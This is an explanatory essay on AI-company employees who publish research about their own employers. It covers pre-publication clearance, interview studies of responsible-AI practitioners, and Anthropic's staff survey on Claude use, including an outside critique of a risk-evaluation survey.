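# Employee-Researchers Who Publish Studies of Their Own Employers' AI Practices

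## What insider research is and how company review works

An insider study is a published study of a company's people, processes or systems with at least one author who works for that company. Some of what the public knows about how AI companies handle safety comes from such studies. A small number of firms, among them Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, hold the models and test results and employ the people who make release decisions. Outsiders mostly see what these firms decide to show. The firms also employ researchers who publish in journals and at conferences, some of whom have studied their own workplace. Many of these researchers belong to teams for "responsible AI" (RAI), the industry's term for work meant to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Their employer reads the paper before any journal does, in a check called pre-publication review, and may leave it unchanged,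 change it, delay it or block it.

### Colleagues, systems and official reports

Some insiders interview or survey their colleagues, such as engineers who have to decide whether a product is fair enough to ship. Because these studies rely on what colleagues say, they are open to social desirability bias, people's tendency to give the answers they think the asker or their employer wants.

Other insiders study the company's systems, for example by auditing a ranking algorithm or testing a model for bias, with access to code, logs and user data. This evidence is more reliable in one respect, because an engineer's wish to please does not change what is in a log file. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurements without the same access, and the company has a say in which systems its staff measure.

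Staff also write official company reports. For AI models, these are usually launch safety reports, often called "system cards", in which a developer describes the testing and risks of a model it releases. Employees do the work, but the document is the company's own statement and no journal has to accept it. A favourable result in a conference paper has at least passed review by a few people with no stake in the product. The two categories can overlap, since a company can post a staff survey on its own website with the authors' names and full methods, publishing a study of colleagues the same way it publishes an official report.

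### The argument over being "native"

Social scientists have long disagreed about whether members of an organisation can study it properly. According to Peterson and McNamee (2020), anthropologists coined the phrase "going native" to warn scholars against becoming too enmeshed with the people they studied. On this older view, employees who study their own workplace have that problem from the start.

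Brannick and Coghlan (2007), in *In Defense of Being "Native"*, define insider research as research by complete members of an organisation, in and on that organisation. They find no inherent reason why being native is a problem in any of three schools of method: positivism, which looks for regularities that a detached observer could confirm; hermeneutics, which interprets the meanings people give to what they do; and action research, which studies an organisation while trying to change it. They also discuss the practical issues of access, "preunderstanding" (what the researcher already knows), the double role of researcher and employee, and office politics.

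Employees who study their own employers can still struggle to get access to people and data. Knowles (2008), in *My Colleagues and My Filing Cabinet*, described master's students at Westminster Business School who held jobs and researched their own workplaces. Many of the 14 such students in 2005–6 had difficulties, and some could not get permission to interview their colleagues or to use, for research, the documents they worked with every day. One student asked for demographic data as she was leaving her firm. After three weeks of emails and repeated assurances about confidentiality, an HR adviser refused without giving a reason. Eleven of the 14 students had not mentioned access in their research plans, and 17 of 25 plans in a later group also left it out.

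This was a small group of novices, but the distinction Knowles takes from Brannick and Coghlan between primary and secondary access also applies to AI companies. Insiders have primary access, meaning entry to the organisation, but they still need permission for secondary access to particular departments, files and levels of seniority. Knowles cites a researcher who could attend every management meeting except those about strategy. At an AI company, the equivalent would presumably be the meeting about whether to release a product.

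Insiders also benefit from prior knowledge. They know what the acronyms stand for and which policies everyone ignores, and people may talk more freely to somebody who does the same job. In *Pre-understanding*, Alvesson and Sandberg (2021) argue that researchers can use such knowledge if they think hard about how it affects their results. Mats Alvesson had earlier coined the term "at-home ethnography" for studies of a setting in which the researcher takes part on more or less equal terms with everyone else. Anthropologists worry about how to get inside an unfamiliar setting, but Alvesson worried that insiders would struggle to notice what everybody at work takes for granted.

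In *Losing My Religion?*, Jarvis, Clarke and Knights (2011) studied their own profession. They conducted 54 interviews in the business schools of eight UK universities, twelve of them at their own institutions, and kept journals. Almost every interviewee brought up "autonomy", and even many of the disillusioned ones thought it was what made academic life unique. The researchers admitted that academics rarely ask what the word means. An employee of a company whose staff all describe it as serious about safety would face the same difficulty in questioning what that means. Insider research need not favour the employer, though. Jarvis and colleagues noticed that their interviewees had volunteered and usually had something critical to say.

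The two roles can also conflict. A colleague may tell the researcher something in confidence that the researcher's job obliges them to pass on. Knowles takes this dilemma from the work of Rosalie Holian, who met a "backlash" when she studied matters her own organisation preferred not to discuss. Smyth and Holian nonetheless see large opportunities in the double role, because an insider's findings can affect the organisation. It is unclear how long someone can keep up both roles. *Roles and identity work in “at-home” ethnography* draws on two projects by corporate executives who studied their own firms, and the executives eventually left for academia.

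Alvesson's list of dangers includes the risk to one's career and the wish not to hurt colleagues. For AI companies, the list should also include the employer's say over what gets published. Insider studies come largely from academics who examine universities, or from students who examine their employer and submit the dissertation to a university. Their organisations could refuse them data, but did not normally decide whether the finished manuscript would be published. Brannick and Coghlan argue persuasively that membership alone is no reason to dismiss a study. But they are defending the researcher, who at an AI company shares the decision to publish with the employer.

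### A paper's path through clearance

AI companies tend to keep their clearance rules internal. Two first-hand accounts of Google's rules became public in December 2020, when a dispute over one paper led to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced both accounts, an email from Gebru and one from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research. Dean told staff that every paper goes through review before it is submitted outside the company, that reviewers require two weeks, and that they often want changes or find a paper unsuitable to submit. Government laboratories, which face some of the same problems, publish their procedures. Together, these sources give a fair picture of a typical review, though the order of the steps will differ from firm to firm.

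Review can begin before there is a paper. Gebru wrote that her team had told the public relations and policy staff of its plan before writing anything, and Google made early consultation a rule for certain subjects that year, as Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Early consultation alerts the company to work that will cause trouble later, and it may save the author some months. At this point, the topic itself can change. This kind of influence is the hardest to detect because a study that nobody starts leaves no draft.

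A researcher's manager and a few technical colleagues read the draft. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), five people typically read it: the group leader, two technical reviewers, the division chief and a member of an editorial board. The board's chair then makes a quick final check. At Google, the disputed paper went to a subject expert, Gebru's manager and nearly 30 colleagues before it entered the company's approval system, PubApprove, according to a staff letter covered in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020).

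This step serves quality, which employers have good reason to care about. After an investigation in 2002 found that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had committed fraud at Bell Labs, the laboratory said it would encourage more internal peer review and clarify supervisors' duty to review papers, CBS News reported. A manager can remove a claim that the data do not support, ask for another experiment, or tell the author to spend the month on something else. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the manager wants rigour or delay.

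Patent and trade-secret reviewers look for things the company could lose by publishing. In the United States an inventor can apply for a patent up to a year after first publication, but publishing before applying can forfeit rights abroad. In guidance for staff of Argonne National Laboratory, Lundvick therefore tells employees and their managers to report an invention before any paper discloses it. The patent group at another government laboratory used to read every paper, talk and poster, but authors have had to check their own since June 2021, according to Berkeley Lab's *Change in publication review policy*. AA Thornton, a firm of patent attorneys, advises starting the review several weeks before a submission deadline because approval may take several rounds of amendment. Google's standard review also looks for trade secrets, according to Techzine, which relayed Reuters' reporting. Reviewers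 can delay a paper or limit its technical detail, and in a study of the company's own systems, readers may need the missing detail to check the result.

Privacy reviewers protect users whose data appear in a study and colleagues who talked to the researcher. They can remove data from the study, sometimes a lot of it, even when everyone means well. In her own research, Knowles identified her students by number and left out their gender, their employer's name and line of business, and any job titles used by only one organisation. This is good practice, but it would prevent a reader from telling whether a complaint about a safety process came from a new hire or from the person in charge of it. Confidentiality is also an easy ground for refusal because the researcher can seldom show that it does not apply.

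Lawyers check the draft against contracts and regulations. A partner in a joint venture or research collaboration may have a right to approve publications, as AA Thornton points out. US export rules exempt "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* cautions state universities that a company's prepublication review affects whether results meet that test. Lawyers also have reason to worry about sentences in which employees describe harm from their company's product, since these could later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. They may well edit the sentences that make a study of safety practices worth reading.

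Policy staff deal with governments and communications staff with the press, and both want to keep the company from contradicting itself in public. They too work mainly on wording. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (Reuters, 2020) describes a case in which company reviewers asked for a change to a paper on understanding foreign languages, and the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. In the published version, they wrote in one sentence that they used Google Translate and in another that part of the method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so the reader has to connect the two. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails over another paper. Even if a paper is published nearly intact, an author who has been through a process like that may pick an easier subject next time.

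The last approver controls a paper's release. In ELinfonet's *Speeches and Public Writing Policy*, a template for human resources departments, that is the communications office, which decides after the manager has agreed. If the company refuses, the manuscript becomes a blocked paper, and if refusals fall more often on unfavourable findings, the result is selective publication. The company may also issue a withdrawal order, an instruction to pull a submitted paper or remove the employees' names from it. According to the staff letter, Google's managers gave employees that choice over the disputed paper. If the names are removed and outside co-authors then publish the text, readers can't tell from it that people inside the company helped to write it, which is the fact that gave it special weight.

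Rules on timing also leave room for discretion. To counter Dean's point about the two-week rule, the same letter cited internal data in which most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 percent came after it, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. The letter was written in Gebru's defense, but if its figures are right, Google mostly did not enforce the rule, and anyone who wants to stop a particular paper can invoke a rule like that selectively.

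### What a reviewer may refuse

Every employer in this field reviews papers somehow, so the grounds for refusal matter more than whether a review takes place. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions*, written for academics with outside sponsors, distinguishes publication reviews from publication restrictions. A review is meant only to remove proprietary or confidential information within 120 days, while a restriction prevents researchers from publishing freely without approval. The process Dean described is a restriction by that standard.

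Other employers have given up some of this power in writing. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Policy Review Guidance for Scientific Publications*, scientists add a disclaimer and give their supervisor a copy, but they don't need the supervisor's approval on policy grounds. Even the CIA promises not to refuse former staff permission to publish solely because their writing may embarrass the agency. For current staff, its review board also considers whether a text is appropriate to the author's position, and a researcher employed by an AI company is closer to current staff than to former staff.

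A company can also change its process at short notice. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, reports that in 2025 Meta imposed an additional review on its Fundamental AI Research lab, FAIR, and that some members resented it. heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts can be true, since an extra review can slow and discourage authors even if the company never refuses a paper.

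Confidentiality terms in an employment contract give the company control over what the author can disclose, not just over the manuscript, and an employee who breaks them can be dismissed. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that OpenAI parted ways in 2026 with three researchers who, the company said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whistleblower protections limit such terms, and in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns in good faith, but the right to report a concern does not include a right to publish a paper.

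### Peer review and ethics review

Peer review usually comes after company clearance. A journal or conference sends the manuscript to specialists outside the author's team, who judge whether the methods support the conclusions. An author can take a rejected paper to another journal, but an employer's refusal applies to every journal. Peer reviewers also see only the manuscript that the company cleared, so they can notice a weak statistic but can't tell that someone in communications removed an interview quotation.

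An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, protects participants and does its main work before the researcher collects any data. Knowles lists the participants' rights: privacy, freedom from pressure to take part, freedom to withdraw at any time, and full information. These are harder to secure among colleagues. *A personal insight into researcher positionality* (2012), a reflective paper from nursing research, urges insiders to consider the potential risks to participants carefully. An employee who gets a survey from the company's safety team may well wonder who will see the answers and how a refusal would look, and a competent board will ask about that. The board's job does not include checking whether the company intends to publish an unwelcome result, so the company can still withhold the findings after the board has approved the study and every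 participant has given informed consent.

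## Microsoft and Google researchers interview AI practitioners

Researchers at Microsoft and Google have published several studies based on interviews with people who build AI products or try to make them fairer. For *RAI Advocacy* (2025), Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 22 people who try to persuade others at work to take responsible AI seriously. Sixteen of them worked for the same company as two of the authors. The byline lists Passi and Vorvoreanu at Microsoft and Duran at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte.

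### Sixteen colleagues and six others

The researchers looked for people who called themselves advocates for RAI, whether or not it was their job. They advertised on discussion groups and email lists and asked interviewees to suggest others, first inside the company and later outside it. Eight of the 22 interviewees had RAI in their job descriptions. Another six volunteered for formal RAI work, such as training product teams, and the remaining eight raised the subject when it was relevant to their ordinary jobs.

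People who think RAI is a waste of time were unlikely to volunteer, so the study gives one side of many workplace arguments. That suits its purpose, which was to find out how advocates persuade people, but the interviews can't establish whether the advocates were right about a particular product or boss.

Each session began with an unrecorded talk in which the researchers explained the study, addressed worries about confidentiality, and described tension over responsible AI as inevitable and productive. They started the video only when the participant was ready, then asked for examples of advocacy, pressure and push-back, and for advice to others in the same position. The interviews lasted between 29 and 69 minutes, with an average of 54.

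The opening talk probably made people franker, but no transcript shows what the interviewers promised or how strongly they hinted that conflict was normal. This would be a serious problem if the authors were counting how often colleagues resist RAI, but it matters less because they were collecting tactics.

Passi led a first round of coding, in which the researchers labeled passages of transcript by what they described. They identified 21 strategies in 184 excerpts about advocacy. Duran and Passi then merged overlapping strategies, leaving 14. For example, "Find the lowest common denominator" became part of tying RAI to business goals. In a second round, the researchers sorted the obstacles that people described into five challenges and matched the strategies to those challenges.

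Some colleagues don't know about responsible AI (RAI). One advocate showed executives a table with 50 rows, all of them red, in a format the executives already used to track progress. When they asked for improvement, the advocate could tell them how many people and how much time it would take. Other colleagues know the principles but don't see how they apply to their own product. Advocates point these colleagues to company policy, or tell a team that something it has already done, such as keeping AI away from confidential emails, counts as an RAI safeguard.

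The third challenge is hostility. One participant had heard a colleague warn that "the RAI people will not be happy", and some advocates avoid the term RAI and talk about good design instead. The last two challenges are uncertainty about whether a feature poses a risk and uncertainty about what to do if it does. Advocates bring in people with other expertise, write a page of guidance for one team, or settle for a partial fix.

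These tactics don't always work. Early in their career, one participant presented an executive with a business case about what customers wanted. The executive took it as an accusation that the technology was racist and rejected the premise.

Duran and colleagues treat the emotional toll as a separate finding. One advocate called the planning, the advocacy itself and the repeated refusals of resources "taxing", and said the refusals hurt one's self-esteem. Another complained that leaders would say "yes, yes, we love RAI" but did not write it into the company's goals or give people credit for it. Several wondered how long they could go on. Duran and colleagues conclude that RAI work depends on this advocacy, which is unsustainable in its current form, and that companies should make it part of people's jobs and reward it. They also quote one participant who said of top management, "I don't think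 C-suite gives a fuck, like, at all", and argue that this needs to change whether it is perception or reality.

A paper with two Microsoft authors included an unusually rude remark about senior leadership for a published interview study. This suggests that companies don't only let their researchers publish praise. But the authors give no participant number for the remark, though they give one for nearly every other quotation of any length, and they don't say whose C-suite the speaker meant.

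### Candour in exchange for a missing name

Duran and colleagues argue that they needed inside access because employees hesitate to talk about "unreasonable" colleagues or leaders who don't care, particularly with people from other companies. They add that the sixteen interviewees already knew the research group's reputation. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) lend this some support in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a study led from outside the industry. They contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Duran and colleagues don't report how many people turned them down, so the two rates can't be compared.

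The six people at other organisations, however, voiced concerns that the authors call "eerily similar" to those of their own colleagues. If the six were just as candid, sharing an employer with the interviewer mattered less than the authors suggest, and an introduction from a mutual contact may have been enough to get candid answers. If they were less candid, the authors had a reason to report their answers separately.

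The researchers reported all 22 interviews together. They justify this by saying that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes, and that the six outsiders confirmed it. But they also write that they interviewed their sixteen colleagues first and reached saturation about halfway through the 22 interviews, so the themes had apparently settled before they spoke to anyone outside the company. By their own account, this is mostly a study of one company with a small check added at the end. Two of the 22 participants worked at non-profits and must be among the six outsiders, which leaves four people from other large technology companies.

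Microsoft's name appears in the authors' affiliations and email addresses but not in the text about the study. The authors quote or cite 17 participants by number, and at most six of them worked outside Microsoft, so at least eleven were the authors' colleagues. For the same reason, any statement true of seven or more participants must be true of at least one Microsoft employee. If every participant was equally likely to have made the comment about the C-suite, the chance that it came from a Microsoft employee is 16 in 22, or about 73 percent. That is enough to suspect that the comment was about Microsoft's leadership, but not enough to publish it as a finding.

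Duran and colleagues had a decent reason for not naming the company, since many participants asked them not to disclose their employer, their formal role or details of their work. But the paper says that sixteen participants shared an employer with two authors, so anyone who checks the byline knows where the sixteen worked. Readers can't connect a complaint to the company because the answers are pooled. They could have labelled each quotation "main company" or "elsewhere", and it would be hard to identify one person in a workforce as large as Microsoft's from that label alone. The labels would have made the paper more informative and much more awkward for the employer.

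It is unclear whether the authors considered this or whether anyone at the company had a view, because the paper never mentions pre-publication review. The limitations section covers social desirability bias, faulty memory, topics that participants may have avoided, and how fast AI changes. The authors also warn that they collected the data when the political climate in the United States favoured responsible AI, and that advocacy may look different in companies eager to follow a new political mood. They do not list their employment as a limit on what they could report.

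They come closest in an ethical statement, where they describe themselves as an "internal research team at a large technology company" and discuss the risk this poses to participants' reputations, but not the risk it poses to the paper. The omission is strange because their literature review describes the "moral mum effect", the reluctance of employees to raise ethical objections at work, and two of the three authors are employees themselves.

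### Spreading the interviews over many companies

Studying a single company was unusual. Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, asked product teams at ten companies what they needed to make their systems fairer, and most later researchers also studied several companies. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with practitioners to write a fairness checklist. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked how organisations help or hinder responsible AI work. Ali and colleagues examined whether companies act on the principles they announce. Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed practitioners and the people who train them.

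| Study | Where the authors worked | Participants | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein and colleagues | Four of five at Microsoft | 35 interviewed, 267 surveyed | 10 companies in the interviews |
| Madaio and colleagues (2020) | Three of four at Microsoft, the fourth a summer intern there | 48 | 12 companies |
| Rakova and colleagues | Partnership on AI, Accenture, Spotify | 26 | 19 organisations |
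| Ali and colleagues | Three of four at Stanford, one at Google | 25 | Number not given |
| Madaio and colleagues (2024) | Five of seven at Google | 16 practitioners, 24 educators | 16 organisations |
| Duran and colleagues | Two of three at Microsoft | 22 | 16 at one company, 6 elsewhere |

The two oldest studies predate the boom in generative AI, and the companies have since reorganised their ethics work, but the studies still show how this kind of research came to be anonymous. Holstein and colleagues looked for news stories about unfair AI products and approached the teams responsible. Many of the people they contacted were keen to help but feared that their team's or company's identity would leak to the press. Some distrusted researchers, citing academics who had benefited from publicly criticising a product without helping to fix it. Others worried about revealing trade secrets, and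 contacts often declined to take part.

In response, the researchers promised not to link findings to any person, team or company, to destroy the recordings after transcription, and to let interviewees review their own quotations, with identifying details removed, before publication. All 29 people in the main round then agreed to be recorded. Because of these promises, readers, unlike the researchers, do not know which interview concerned which public embarrassment.

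Later teams had to make similar concessions. Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews and took notes in the rest, and several participants asked to check the notes to make sure nobody could identify them. Four of the 25 people who spoke to Ali and colleagues refused to be recorded because of the risk to their position. In the 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues began each session by suggesting that participants not share confidential information, and afterwards removed the names of participants' companies from the transcripts.

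These are ordinary good practices, but they filter out a lot of material before any company reviewer reads the manuscript. Participants who check their quotations can soften them. Participants who have just been reminded about confidential information may well leave out a launch that went wrong, since the details are usually confidential.

### How critical the studies are, and of whom

Holstein and colleagues mostly criticise other academics. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms for removing bias from a model, while most interviewees thought data collection was the best place to intervene. Many published methods also require demographic details about individual users, which product teams often lack. The criticism is fair, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to object to it.

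The 2020 checklist study is more critical of employers. Participants told Madaio and colleagues that fairness work happened by chance, that the people who pushed for it worried about their careers, and that companies rewarded speed. One felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel". Another had watched senior staff urge a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers. The researchers attribute these problems to "organizational culture". In their limitations paragraph, they recommend that future work cover other sectors, technologies and job roles, but they do not mention Microsoft.

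The employer also got something it could use. Two team members had drafted the first version of the checklist with others at their institution, and the finished version, *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio, Stark and colleagues, is on Microsoft's website. Some of the team later studied how practitioners adapt it, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues. A company has good reason to welcome research that finds a problem among "practitioners" and produces a tool for fixing it. The tool may still be good, but this incentive may help explain why studies of what practitioners need are more common than studies of what one named company failed to do.

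None of the 2021 study's authors worked for Microsoft or Google, and they describe organisations less favourably. Rakova and colleagues report that companies most commonly acted on responsible AI only when the press or regulators forced them to. Many participants said their colleagues could treat the subject as a "taboo topic", and 11 of the 26 did their responsible AI work in their own time. Some got attention in meetings by asking what would happen if the investigative newsroom ProPublica found out. But the authors group their results into prevalent practices, emerging practices and an aspirational future, which makes even a damning result read like the first stage of a plan. Interviewees listed consistent norms for publication and release among the emerging practices that helped, which is relevant because companies disclose so little about their own norms.

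Ali and colleagues are the most severe. They organise their study around "decoupling", a term from organisational theory for a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does, or between what it does and what this achieves. They argue that ethics workers usually have no authority to delay a product. Managers set launch dates and judge teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, which a fairer model may not improve. Ethics workers rely on personal relationships instead of authority, but frequent reorganisations break these up, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

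Ali and colleagues also spoke to a few people outside the ethics teams, which makes their evidence less one-sided. A director they call Siva bristled when asked whether he had ever consulted his company's fairness team. He said that the company was "well-managed" and that such issues rarely surfaced, although academics had criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether their company had a team for RAI or AI ethics. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. Ten acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but the replies are consistent with the rest of the account.

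The lead author, who was at Stanford, conducted every interview, so participants were not confiding in a colleague, and no technology company could end her job over the results. One of her coauthors, Andrew Smart, was a Google employee, yet the paper reports that many participants cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as evidence of the risks in this work. It also quotes the corporate values of Meta ("move fast") and Amazon ("bias for action"). Gebru's departure and these values were already public. For their own findings, such as Siva's denial, the researchers withhold the company's name to protect him, so readers cannot tell which company employs this director.

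In the 2024 study, five authors at Google and two co-authors criticize the AI profession. Madaio and colleagues found that responsible AI training tends to treat fairness as a calculation because that suits engineers, and they ask why the AI field keeps reproducing technical values after decades of objections. Their interviewees criticized employers more directly. One called company training on AI principles a "very weird sanitized version of ethics". Another described employees who knew their company had such principles but could not name one. Some people who wrote training material had lost their jobs or moved to other teams.

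These authors are more open than Duran and colleagues about their own position. They state that all seven worked as researchers at a large technology company during the study or still did, that many had helped to build RAI tools, and that this may have affected the questions they asked and the people they recruited. They do not discuss whether it affected what they could publish. They also did not analyse the training materials, partly because access was restricted. That is a loss, because they could have used the documents to check whether the interviewees were describing them fairly.

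The evidence doesn't quite support ranking the six studies by their researchers' distance from the companies, with the Stanford-led paper as the harshest and the Microsoft papers as the mildest. Duran and colleagues printed the crudest remark of all, and researchers who want to learn what teams need will naturally sound kinder than researchers who test for hypocrisy. Because the six papers differ in their questions and years, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the employer. None of the papers attaches a participant's complaint to a named company, except where the facts were already in the news.

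### A finding about everyone in general

Spreading interviews over many companies protects participants. If twelve firms took part, a manager who recognises an anecdote still can't be sure it came from their own team. Judging by the reviewers' interests, it probably also makes clearance easier, because lawyers and communications staff would find little to delete in a sentence like "participants described pressure to launch". Neither Duran and colleagues nor the 2023 and 2024 studies describe any review by an employer, so outsiders don't know whether it shaped these papers.

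Anonymity prevents readers from learning which companies the findings describe. A small minority of the people interviewed by Ali and colleagues described a formal process in which every new product gets an early impact assessment and a committee must approve the sensitive ones. Most described no such process. One participant in the 2025 study mentioned a committee that could tell a team "you've got to meet this minimum bar, or you cannot ship". A customer or a regulator would want to know which companies have such a committee. The researchers presumably know, but they report the difference between companies only as a difference between "some participants" and others.

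The number of organisations in each study can also overstate how broad its sample is. Madaio and colleagues' 2024 study drew 40 participants from 16 organisations, but it breaks them down by job and not by employer. With at least one person from each organisation, as many as 25 could have come from a single firm. Google may well have supplied a large share, since the researchers recruited partly through their own professional contacts. The 26 participants in the 2021 study came from 19 organisations, so most of these must have had only one representative, whose view would be weak evidence about the company even if the researchers were free to name it.

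Claims based on anonymous interviews tend to get broader as other people summarise them. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, which helped to fund the work of Ali and colleagues, first covered it in *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), which specified that 21 of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI. Six months later, the institute's policy brief, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), described all 25 as AI ethics practitioners. It also stated that relatively few companies had "institutionalized meaningful change" and recommended regulation. The recommendation may be right, but 25 interviews at an undisclosed number of companies can't show how many have changed, and no company can dispute the claim because it doesn't mention any.

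Duran and colleagues are more careful and say that their findings do not describe the whole industry. The findings don't describe Microsoft by name either, so they aren't tied to any specific company and no executive has to respond to them.

The agreement between the studies still shows that these complaints are common among people who do this work. From late 2019, when Rakova and colleagues did their interviews, to the 2025 paper by Duran and colleagues, different researchers heard much the same story from different people: support from the top was weak, launch dates took priority, and volunteers did much of the work. One bad manager or one sympathetic interviewer could hardly explain that. Researchers could learn whether the complaints are equally common at every company by labeling each quotation with a letter for the speaker's firm, as long as enough people from each firm took part to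 hide the individuals. Readers could then at least see whether the worst accounts all came from one company.

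## Anthropic surveys its own engineers

Unlike those interview studies, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* lets readers tell which company a complaint is about, because every participant worked at Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) posted the study on its own website. Saffron Huang and six colleagues surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They also analysed 200,000 transcripts of employees' sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, edits files and runs commands. The study is more about productivity and working habits than about responsible AI, but it bears on safety because these employees build Claude and increasingly let it write their code, which somebody has to be able to check.

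### More output, less practice

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50 percent. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28 and 20 percent. They estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would otherwise have gone undone, such as interactive dashboards, documentation and experiments that would have taken a person too much time. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

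| Measure | Earlier | August 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work using Claude | 28% (August 2024) | 59% | Staff estimates |
| Productivity gain | 20% (August 2024) | 50% | Staff estimates |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 (February 2025) | 3.8 | Transcripts |
| Longest run of tool calls | 9.8 (February 2025) | 21.2 | Transcripts |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 (February 2025) | 4.1 | Transcripts |
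| Share of use that builds new features | 14.3% (February 2025) | 36.9% | Transcripts |

A tool call is one action by Claude, such as editing a file, and a human turn is one message from the employee. On the complexity scale, 1 means a basic edit and 5 means work that would take an expert weeks or months.

Interviewees were less positive than these figures suggest. Some feared that their skills were fading. One used to explore every setting of a new tool to learn it, but now asked AI. Another said that people who debug a hard problem by hand learn how the whole system works, whereas Claude takes them straight to the problem. Anthropic's researchers describe a "paradox of supervision", in which employees need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One interviewee worried much more about this problem than about their own abilities. A security engineer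 recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of mistake that only an experienced person would catch.

Claude also answers questions that colleagues used to answer. One employee sent it 80 to 90 percent of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but granted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their team worked together.

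The employees were talking to their employer's researchers about their employer's main product, so they probably meant what they said. But some of their worries also imply a high opinion of Claude, such as the fear that it will make engineers irrelevant. Some respondents spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what the code did. That finding is less dramatic but may be more awkward commercially.

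### Who answered, and what they could say

The researchers got 68 responses by posting the survey in several of the company's Slack channels. They then picked 20 teams from the organisation chart and messaged five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people they messaged, 64 (31 percent) answered. They interviewed the first 53 people who responded. They acknowledge in the appendix that people who use Claude eagerly or have strong opinions about it may have been more likely to reply.

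An example with invented percentages shows how much nonresponse could skew the results. Suppose the 64 people who answered the direct messages used Claude in 60 percent of their work on average, and the 143 who didn't answer used it in 40 percent. The average for all 207 would be (64 × 60 + 143 × 40) / 207, or about 46 percent, so the survey would overstate use by about 14 points even if every answer was accurate. The error could go the other way if the heaviest users were too busy to reply.

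The researchers could have tested for this by reporting the 68 and the 64 separately, but the study gives only combined results. If the volunteers from Slack used Claude much more than the people picked from the chart, enthusiasm was probably inflating the average.

Anthropic also published the questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*. Respondents chose from bands such as 0–20 percent and 20–40 percent. If the researchers took the midpoint of each band, an average such as 59 percent could be off by up to ten points in either direction. The lowest band is a particular problem for the 27 percent figure, because employees who would have done all of the work anyway still had to choose 0–20 percent, which would count as 10 percent if the researchers used midpoints.

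The question about productivity offered one answer for getting less done, one for no significant change and six for getting more done. An employee whom Claude slowed down by a fifth could not report the size of the loss, and the six options for gains suggest that a gain is the normal answer.

The figures for a year earlier come from memory, and employees who felt that Claude had improved could have given a low number to match. The wording also differed, with questions about the past covering "Claude/other AI tools" and questions about the present covering only Claude. Employees who read the questions literally would have included other companies' products in the earlier figure, so Claude's share may have grown more than the study reports. This error works against the company's interest, which suggests carelessness more than spin.

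A bigger problem is that none of the survey's 24 questions covered fading skills, supervision or mentoring, which came up in the interviews. As a result, the study has percentages for the gains but mostly quotations for the drawbacks, and a reader can't tell how many employees share the worry about supervision.

### What the employer wants to hear

Respondents are asked for their name in the first question on the form and their team in the fourth. Social desirability bias is an obvious risk when Anthropic's own researchers ask its staff, by name, how useful its product is. The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have inflated their assessments and say future research would benefit from anonymous answers.

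The researchers needed respondents' names to know whom to interview. They could also have used the names to compare each person's estimates with their Claude Code records, which would have given some idea of how much people exaggerate, but they report no such comparison.

It isn't always obvious which answer the employer would prefer. In a productivity survey, it is presumably that Claude helps a lot, but at a company that talks so much about safety, it may also be respectable to express worry about supervising AI. When the company is assessing whether a model is dangerous, the convenient answer is that the model can't do very much.

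Early in 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on their answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument as an outside evaluator. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling a danger level in or out. One table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance", which could mean 49 percent or zero.

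Five of the 16 initially answered differently. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no.

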